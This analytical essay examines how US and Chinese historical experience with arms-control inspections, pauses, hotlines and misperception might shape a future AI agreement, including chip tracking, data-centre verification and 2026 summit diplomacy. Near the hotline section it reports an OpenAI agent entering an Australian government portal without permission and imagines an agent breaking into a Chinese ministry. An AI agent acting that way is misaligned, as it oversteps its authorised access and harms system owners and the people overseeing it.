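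A weak state has more to fear from openness if other countries overestimate its strength. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and this was safe only as long as nobody knew. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of 1955, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet security then depended on keeping the Americans from knowing how weak the country was. Khrushchev's later boasts about his missiles would have been pointless with American inspectors in the country.

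A weak state's secrecy can look just like cheating to the other side. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear and biological programmes. By 1996 it had suspended them, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, but the United States found none after it invaded in 2003.

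Coe and Vaynman report that the three rivalries they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That doesn't show that fear of inspectors caused all of those arms races. Their theory also makes it hard to tell why a government refuses inspections, since one that was cheating would give the same excuse as one that was only afraid. Iraq's government was cheating at first and later was only afraid.

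### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted a good deal of inspection, though many Americans assume that it will not. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and international inspectors have visited its chemical sites hundreds of times. China also gains from the treaty, because inspectors check Japan's work to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China. Around 1980, China let the CIA equip listening posts in Xinjiang, with Chinese staff, to follow Soviet missile tests that the Americans could no longer monitor from Iran. In the late 1990s, it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops near their shared borders and to let one another's officers check compliance.

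China's cooperation has been narrower on nuclear matters. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect a few civilian sites it chooses, as the other recognised nuclear powers do, but no foreign inspector has ever counted its warheads. In 2002 it became the first of these powers to bring into force an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information, though the Chinese version mostly covers nuclear trade with other countries. It stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stock after the 2016 figures, while it was building reactors that could produce more.

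China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. The treaty provides for twelve monitoring facilities in China, the first of which was certified only in 2016. Data from the Chinese stations stopped for a time in 2018 and 2019. American officials called this suspicious, while the organisation that runs the network attributed it to unfinished contracts. In February 2026 an American official accused China of having secretly set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied this, and the organisation's data did not confirm the accusation.

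China's position in the negotiations on that treaty is the best sign of what the *Yinhe* memory might mean in practice. China argued that one country's intelligence should not be enough to start an inspection, and it wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council to approve each one. The United States wanted a simple majority. The negotiators settled on 30 votes and agreed to allow intelligence as evidence if a country had obtained it lawfully.

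The United States has also said in recent years that it cannot certify that China is meeting its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents. The convention lets any member demand a search of a suspect site at short notice, but no member, including the United States, has done so in nearly thirty years.

The United States also restricts inspectors. A 1998 law allows the president to refuse a short-notice chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 Washington rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly because it might expose military and commercial secrets. This record makes Beijing's attitude look less exceptional. China tends to accept inspectors from an international body that applies the same rules to other countries, but it keeps them away from its nuclear weapons.

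### What inspectors could check

Researchers have written many plans for verifying an AI agreement, and nearly all start with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these plans. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. It divides the work into tracking new chips, checking that known data centres follow the rules, and finding undeclared chips.

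New chips are the easiest to track as long as few companies can make them. Outside China, production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. But Huawei's chips now come mostly from Chinese factories, which American export controls have encouraged China to build. An agreement would have to either close those factories or place inspectors inside them.

In a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat the computation from one copy to the next to see if they got the same result. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also let inspectors limit how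 fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less exchange. Slow connections would therefore block large training runs but let existing services keep running.

Verification is weakest at finding undeclared chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek needed only about a fifth as many chips to train the model behind R1. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, they will be able to violate an agreement using smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch had located the data centres housing only 15 percent, though it was looking only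 for large ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification is likely to be feasible for many agreements, even if governments need it very soon, but only with political will and some help from the inspected country. It also warns that developers may learn to train one model across several distant sites, and that cheaters could disguise what their chips are doing.

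AI also worsens the trade-off between openness and safety. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian use and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions. A data centre may hold a bank's records, a laboratory's unreleased model and an army's logistics software, all on identical chips.

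This time the stronger side may have as much to fear from inspections as the weaker one. Inspections could show Beijing's rivals how few advanced chips it has and which of them were smuggled. American laboratories would risk losing the methods and model weights that give them their lead, which a visitor could carry away on a small drive. Beijing could also see a cap on AI as a request to stay behind, and there is a precedent. According to one study that Hatz reviews, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to cement American dominance.

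### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip. The agency cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in advanced chips, and American experts who said the technology to locate chips and switch them off remotely was ready.

A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would indeed have required exported AI chips to include a way of checking their location, and Trump's AI action plan, published eight days before the summons, had recommended exploring the idea. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and to time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

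Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief wrote that building in a "kill switch" would give hackers a weakness to exploit. The regulator has never published evidence against the H20, and raising doubts also suited Beijing's policy of favouring Huawei. But the regulator's suspicion was plausible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

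The features that alarmed the regulator also appear in plans for verifying AI agreements. Four of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. Americans see these as ways of making sure both sides comply. In Beijing they can look like a repeat of the *Yinhe* incident, except that the Americans making the accusation could also shut down the chips.

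Inspectors need to know where chips are and roughly what they are doing, but they don't need the power to disable them. Instruments outside the chip, built jointly and open to examination by both countries, would raise fewer fears, much as the sensor at the missile factory gate did. Americans would probably insist on such instruments too. After its experience with Huawei's network equipment, their government is unlikely to welcome a Chinese-designed device in a data centre in Virginia.

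### What nobody has tested

China and the United States have never tried to verify an AI agreement, so every forecast of how they would behave rests on other technologies. Americans who say that China would cheat are reasoning mainly from the Soviet Union, whose biological weapons programme broke a treaty that did not provide for inspections. Chinese officials who expect inspections to be a cover for spying can point to Iraq, where they were used that way. They can also point to the Chinese cargo ship Yinhe, which was searched in 1993 for chemical weapons ingredients and, as China had said, carried none. None of these cases shows what either government would do about data centres.

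Some technical beliefs are just as uncertain. Researchers have rerun training computations in their own laboratories, but no inspector has done so at a site whose owner was trying to deceive the inspector. No one knows how much computing power either country could hide from the other's intelligence services. It is also unknown whether Beijing would let an international body into Alibaba's data centres, as it let one into its chemical plants.

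Governments can test some verification methods before they agree on any limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments, and two years later both countries approved a long-delayed treaty limiting such tests. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together in the 1990s on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme stopped the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs and the Americans decided that openness had harmed them too much.

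An AI version could begin with one small data centre in each country that ran only harmless work. Each side would secretly break the agreed rules on some days, and the other's inspectors would try to identify those days. If the inspectors did little better than chance, a treaty relying on their methods would be worth little, however much the two governments trusted each other.

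## Restraint and warning channels

Governments that can't inspect each other can still show restraint and hope their rivals do the same, or agree to call each other when something goes wrong. The United States, China and the Soviet Union tried both with nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Washington and Beijing began to set up a way to call each other about AI.

### What Americans expect of a pause

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in about two months it set off more than fifty bombs, including the largest ever exploded. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been at work during the negotiations. President Kennedy said the following March that Americans now knew "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

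There was no treaty for Moscow to break. President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France, an American ally, tested its first bomb a few weeks later.

Americans draw the same lesson from détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its missiles with larger ones that carried several warheads each, while American military spending fell. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

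But the freeze did not cover warheads, and the United States had begun to put several on each missile before the Soviets could. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the decade. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, a span that includes most of the years when Brown and others were issuing their warnings.

The best evidence against the American lesson comes from the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty or inspectors. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, but few dispute that it made real cuts in return.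 By then, however, both governments wanted the rivalry to end.

Someone reasoning from 1961 would expect Chinese laboratories to keep training during an AI pause and Americans to find out only when the new model appeared.

### What China expects of limits

Chinese critics of arms control have often pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It divides its members into nuclear powers, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and everyone else, who must not build one. For years Beijing denounced the treaty as a plot by Washington and Moscow to keep their monopoly, and it joined only in 1992, even though its 1964 bomb test qualified it as a nuclear power under the treaty.

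The partial test ban of 1963 is a better example of a rule meant to keep China behind. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which had tested bombs in the open air many times, agreed to test only underground. China was about a year away from its first nuclear test. Kennedy had told his negotiator to ask Khrushchev whether Moscow would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Beijing called the treaty a fraud, refused to sign and tested its bomb in the open air.

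The United States and Russia had stopped nuclear testing by late 1992, when China had carried out far fewer tests than either. China tested seven more devices between October 1993 and July 1996, then declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It had conducted 45 tests in all, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

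Both countries can find support for their fears in that episode. China used the other powers' pause to finish modernising its warheads, as an American pessimist would have predicted. It then accepted a limit that left it with much less test data than the United States, as a Chinese pessimist would have feared. The episode also suggests a more exact forecast than either country's memories do. A country that is behind may keep going until it has what it considers enough, then agree to stop. For AI, this would mean that Beijing's willingness to accept limits depends on how close its laboratories think they are to that point.

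### Restraint that Washington discounted

On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. For about half a century it kept a small arsenal, and analysts believe it stored most warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Few countries have held back for so long in a military technology they had mastered.

Washington never relied on China's no-first-use pledge. Such a pledge is easy to make, and a government could abandon it in the first hour of a war. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but East German papers revealed after German reunification described plans for early nuclear strikes. American officials have also questioned whether China would keep its pledge if conventional weapons threatened its nuclear forces or if it was losing a war over Taiwan.

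China's small nuclear arsenal should have been more persuasive evidence of restraint. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if a state with bad intentions would be unlikely to take it, and a state planning nuclear blackmail would usually want more than a few hundred warheads. But Americans could also think that China was too poor to build more, or that it was hiding some. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, led a Georgetown University study of China's military tunnels that suggested they might hide as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists rejected the figure, which was more than ten times the usual estimate.

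China's current build-up has made its earlier restraint even harder to cite as evidence. In 2024 SIPRI judged that China might have placed about 24 warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time. That July Beijing proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a no-first-use treaty, and it also suspended arms-control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan. Americans who had discounted China's no-first-use pledge when its arsenal was small were not going to trust it while the arsenal was growing. Chinese officials can conclude that fifty years of restraint earned them no credit.

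### The slowdown argument of 2026

In September 2026, American and Chinese leaders each said that slowing AI development would help the other country. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla then called for stricter rules. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Amodei had made the Chinese suspicion more plausible by arguing in the same essay that regulation would require cooperation with China and that China must not become the dominant AI power.

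Which country would gain from a limit depends on what the two countries limit. An equal ceiling on the computing power in a training run would bind American companies first, because they have far more chips. A ceiling on how capable a model may be would let Chinese laboratories, now some months behind, catch up. If each country cut its computing power by the same proportion, China would stay as far behind as it is today. The same would happen if Washington kept its chip controls during a pause and Chinese developers could no longer make up for them with better methods. So the Chinese fear of being kept behind is reasonable about some limits and mistaken about others. The American fear that China would catch up is most reasonable about the ceilings that Beijing should find easiest to accept.

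No government has yet paused AI development, so nobody can check these forecasts directly. The nearest modern test is an agreement about hacking.

### The cyber agreement of 2015

For years Chinese hackers, many of them in the army, had stolen designs and business plans from American companies. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, and in August 2015 the press reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Xi Jinping was due in Washington the next month and sent his security chief ahead to negotiate. On 25 September he and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up regular talks between ministers and a hotline for disputes.

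The best-known figures come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China. In February 2013 it counted more than sixty networks in which these groups were active, and by May 2016 fewer than five.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye credited American pressure, including the indictments, but also Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The count also missed some of the most skilful thefts. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who, they said, worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Their group had reached many victims by breaking into a few companies that run computer systems for other firms. The campaign had begun by 2014 and continued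 after the agreement. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, recorded an attempted intrusion into an American company the day after the two presidents spoke.

Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after the agreement, but that China was by then well outside its terms. Hacking had picked up again around 2017 as relations worsened. The ministers held talks three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced those talks with a new dialogue that met once, in October 2017.

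Americans who expect cheating can point to the thefts that never stopped, but the agreement seems to have brought a year or two of less theft, or at least to have reinforced a decline already under way. It had features that an AI agreement might lack. Private security firms could watch for violations without entering China, and Washington had a specific punishment ready. The terms looked less balanced from Beijing than from Washington, because the agreement banned the kind of hacking that Americans complained about but not the kind at which the National Security Agency excels. Edward Snowden's documents had shown the year before that the agency had broken into Huawei's network.

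### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev's most important private letter to Kennedy took about half a day to get from Moscow to Washington. The Soviet ambassador sent his coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line.

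The Moscow–Washington hotline, popularly remembered as a red telephone, was a teleprinter, because written messages give translators time and leave less room for a careless phrase. Washington and Moscow first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to the scene. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were only going to help the ship, so that Soviet officers wouldn't mistake them for an attack. Ideally, a message about an AI incident would likewise keep the other government from mistaking the incident for an attack.

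Chinese officials, by contrast, have told Americans that a hotline is like a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. Most of the dangerous encounters happen close to China, because American ships and aircraft patrol there. A hotline that makes those patrols safer also makes them easier to continue, and Beijing would prefer them to stop. A weaker country may also benefit when its rival is unsure what it will do.

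China was refusing crisis calls as early as March 1969. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border that month, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him.

### The unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base without permission. American diplomats and commanders telephoned Chinese officials for hours and got no answer. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said afterwards that "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone." China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States wrote in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

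The two presidents already had a direct line by then, under a 1997 agreement. The defence ministries opened their own in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried to use the hotline it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had cut most military contacts six months earlier, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Washington also withheld contact as a punishment, postponing its secretary of state's visit to Beijing.

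Officers in 2001 probably kept silent because they had no authority to speak until the leadership chose a position, whereas the refusal in 2023 was a policy. An incident channel has to work in both situations. Better technology and round-the-clock staff could help when decisions are slow, but not when a government refuses to talk in order to show anger.

China does answer some American calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone to say that none was coming, and reached him again after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Both calls offered reassurance, and China had no grievance to express by refusing them. An AI accident in which an American system damaged something in China would be closer to the cases of 2001 and 2023.

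### AI talks, 2023 to May 2026

Biden and Xi restored military contacts and agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round took place under Biden.

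The two leaders made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry published the commitment in nearly the same words. It required little change from the United States, which had adopted the policy in 2022, and probably little from China, which has always reserved that decision for its top leaders. Even so, Chinese officials had declined earlier American requests to make the commitment publicly.

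Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, regards the Lima statement as "a clear red line". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he suggests that experts review each stage of a nuclear decision and identify where AI is too dangerous. He also advises against rushing into military talks, because nuclear weapons are too sensitive and verification is too hard.

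Trump and Xi said in Busan, South Korea, in 2025 that they would work together on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to resume official talks. Reactions were cautious. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the new channels as having "uncertain promise", while Fudan University (2026) said the summit had put AI into a "more pragmatic framework".

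### September and Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) described the talks as focused on trade and AI. China's commerce ministry counts that round of trade talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

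On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. Xi put it differently, saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

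The two governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that their armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

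Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI.

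| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "fairness and reciprocity" (May) | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (September) |
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one | The same |
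| Military use (Shenzhen) | No major military action without a human involved | Not mentioned; Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

The American wording on the relationship comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued after the May summit. Americans have continued to leave out "respect"; Bessent spoke in November of "balance and reciprocity". Chinese officials have good reason to want the word, given what Chinese schoolbooks teach about the nineteenth-century treaties.

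*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's list of the same agreements, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. Either Chinese officials agreed to the term and then ignored it, or the White House announced an agreement that Beijing did not think it had made. Trump's remark about China's position raises the same doubt.

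That is a reason to treat Bessent's account of Shenzhen with caution. Xi may have privately agreed to a promise about military AI that Beijing preferred not to publish. Or Bessent may have heard Xi's general remark about human control and applied it to the armed forces. The Lima statement somewhat supports the second explanation, since it shows that Beijing will publish such a promise once it has settled the wording.

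Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. A promise about "any military decisions" would cover guns that already fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship, which neither navy is likely to give up. He later spoke of "major military actions", and then said no major operation would be "launched without a human being involved". That last version requires much less, because a person who approves a campaign at the start would satisfy it even if machines chose every target afterwards. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

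### Whether anyone will answer

The commerce ministry counts one meeting of the dialogue so far, in September. It is less clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session. The two men may have treated the presidents' own conversation as the exchange.

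Nobody outside the two governments seems to know who will staff the incident channel. The September texts on AI include no responsible office, no list of incidents that would justify a call and no deadline for making one, and Berkowitz found it unclear what either side would have to report. Trade officials have been in charge so far, whereas the officials in Geneva came from the White House's national security staff and the Chinese foreign ministry. Trade officials meet often and both presidents listen to them, but they also bargain over tariffs and chips. A government angry about a chip rule, such as the one that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, could let the AI channel go quiet along with everything else.

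In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that a government may be unable to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack, and that AI leaves officials little time to work it out. Citing Cold War hotlines and arms-control agreements as precedents, she proposes modest steps: exchanges on safety testing, agreed definitions, and joint or parallel exercises in which officials practise responding to a system failure that looks hostile. The seat-belt argument has little force against these exercises, since rehearsing a software accident doesn't make American patrols easier to fly.

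American and Soviet operators also practiced on the 1963 hotline. They sent each other test messages every hour, day and night, often passages from literature, so they would have noticed a silence quickly. An AI channel could use similar tests at almost no cost, and Washington would learn something about Beijing's intentions from a missed test before a crisis began.

But the officials on the 1963 hotline worked for governments that owned the weapons. Private companies run most advanced AI systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If a similar agent got into a Chinese ministry, the American official on the hotline would first have to learn about it from the company, and the Chinese official might already know.

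## Where the expectations collide: likely misjudgements

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry and the logs did not show whether somebody had sent it, officials in Beijing would rely on what they already believe about Americans, just as American officials in the same position would rely on their beliefs about China. Political scientists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1960s, and several have recently run matching experiments in the two countries.

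### Spirals and failures of deterrence

In his 1976 book, Jervis described two ways leaders can misjudge a rival and end up in a war they wanted to avoid. In the deterrence model, an aggressive government doubts that its rivals will fight, takes concessions meant to calm it as weakness, and demands more. The standard case is Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, neither government wants to attack, but a security dilemma drives both to keep arming. Many people explain the First World War this way.

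An arms spiral is hard to stop because leaders who arm know that they mean no harm and mistakenly assume that their rival knows it too. When the rival arms in reply, they can think of no innocent reason for it and take it as proof of hostility. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, suggests that this mistake is partly self-protection, because leaders who saw that their own weapons frightened others would have to share the blame for the arms race.

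The two models call for opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can be disastrous. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the answer is less simple if the state is insecure, because more weapons and economic pressure may make it more dangerous. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that governments have gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. The British appeasers completely misread Hitler, but Jervis adds that their opponents were also wrong to think he could be stopped without a war.

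Fear and ambition can also produce the same policy. In the 1930s Japan's leaders wanted to control Asia's raw materials because they expected a war with the West and needed supplies to survive it. Jervis doubts that anyone could have made Japan feel safe on terms that China, Britain and the United States would have accepted. Similarly, a government might want a commanding lead in AI purely to feel safe, and its rival would feel no less threatened.

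Most of what Washington and Beijing have done to each other fits both the spiral model and the deterrence model. After the chip controls of October 2022, China put more money and effort into making its own chips. Someone who believes the first model will say that the controls frightened Beijing, and someone who believes the second will say that Beijing wanted its own chips all along and the controls came too late. In principle, a concession could show which explanation is right, because a frightened rival should relax and an ambitious one should take what it can get. When Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, Beijing did neither. It let very few of the chips in and went on protecting Huawei.

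Both countries' memories favour the deterrence model. Americans learned from Munich that concessions encourage aggressors, and the Chinese maxim that "the backward get beaten" also implies that weakness invites attack. Americans could learn about spirals from the missile gap, but they mostly remember having won. The First World War, the usual warning against spirals, is not central to either country's memory.

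People may lean towards deterrence even without such memories. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that standing firm and threatening retaliation come to people intuitively, while diplomacy takes more careful thought. They base this on an experiment in which people decided under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large collection of Cold War documents and a study of Ronald Reagan. An official with a few hours to interpret an AI incident would also be under time pressure.

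### Plans and muddles

In 1968 Jervis proposed that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and mistakes inside their own government, but see only the results of those inside another. Foreigners rarely witness the American government's negotiations with itself, though Jervis considers it a truism that these take up at least as much of its time as negotiations with other countries.

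On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The US government said it had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. That July, CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress. His officers had the agency's street address but roughly estimated its position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets. Their maps showed the Chinese embassy at its old site across the city, and the databases that should have caught the error had not recorded its move in 1996. One officer had doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the strike.

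Hardly anyone in China believed this. The Americans had the best satellites and the most accurate bombs in the world, and it seemed absurd that they had used an old map. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and trapped the ambassador inside for days, and protesters set fire to the consul's residence in Chengdu. President Clinton apologised, but Chinese state television took a few days to report it. Beijing suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. In June an American envoy went to Beijing to explain the error in detail, and the Chinese government told him it was not convincing.

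The American account, that the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake, is probably true. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. But in October 1999 two European newspapers quoted unnamed NATO sources saying the strike was deliberate because the embassy was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this.

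To accept the American explanation for the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, a Chinese official had to believe that the CIA was incompetent, that its checks had failed and that China was hit by chance. It was simpler to believe that the attack was deliberate, which required only the belief that Americans bully weaker countries. Every Chinese pupil had learned that the great powers did this in the nineteenth century, and the American search of the *Yinhe* in 1993 was a recent example.

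Chip policy now gives both governments many chances to repeat the mistake. Washington's rule on rented computing took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese official could easily take the timing for a planned insult, while an American who has worked in government could just as easily believe that nobody at the Commerce Department had checked the president's schedule. Americans oversimplify in a similar way when they say that "China" turned away Nvidia's chips, since Chinese internet companies wanted them.

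American opinion on China is also less uniform than it looks from abroad. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. They found a noticeable range of views on China, but many participants described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", a tendency for people to sound tougher in public than they are. A Chinese analyst who reads only what Americans publish will therefore overestimate how much they agree, and so will a junior American official deciding what it is safe to say.

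### Seeing the other side's point of view

Diplomats often recommend imagining a dispute from the rival's side. *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested that advice in parallel 2016 surveys of the American and Chinese publics about military disputes set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. People in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. Chinese respondents thought much worse of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese ones.

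Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more willing to answer it by escalating. The Chinese respondents already tended to see American moves as displays of resolve, and thinking about the American point of view strengthened that tendency. Someone who believes that Americans want to dominate China will imagine an American planning to do so.

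The surveys are ten years old and dealt with warships and territory, which may provoke people more than data centres do. There is also some contrary evidence. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a more recent preprint about the South China Sea, reports that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, while nationalism consistently increased it. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) asked 6,292 respondents about agreements with China or India on climate change and nuclear proliferation. Prompting them to take the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among people weakly attached to a political party.

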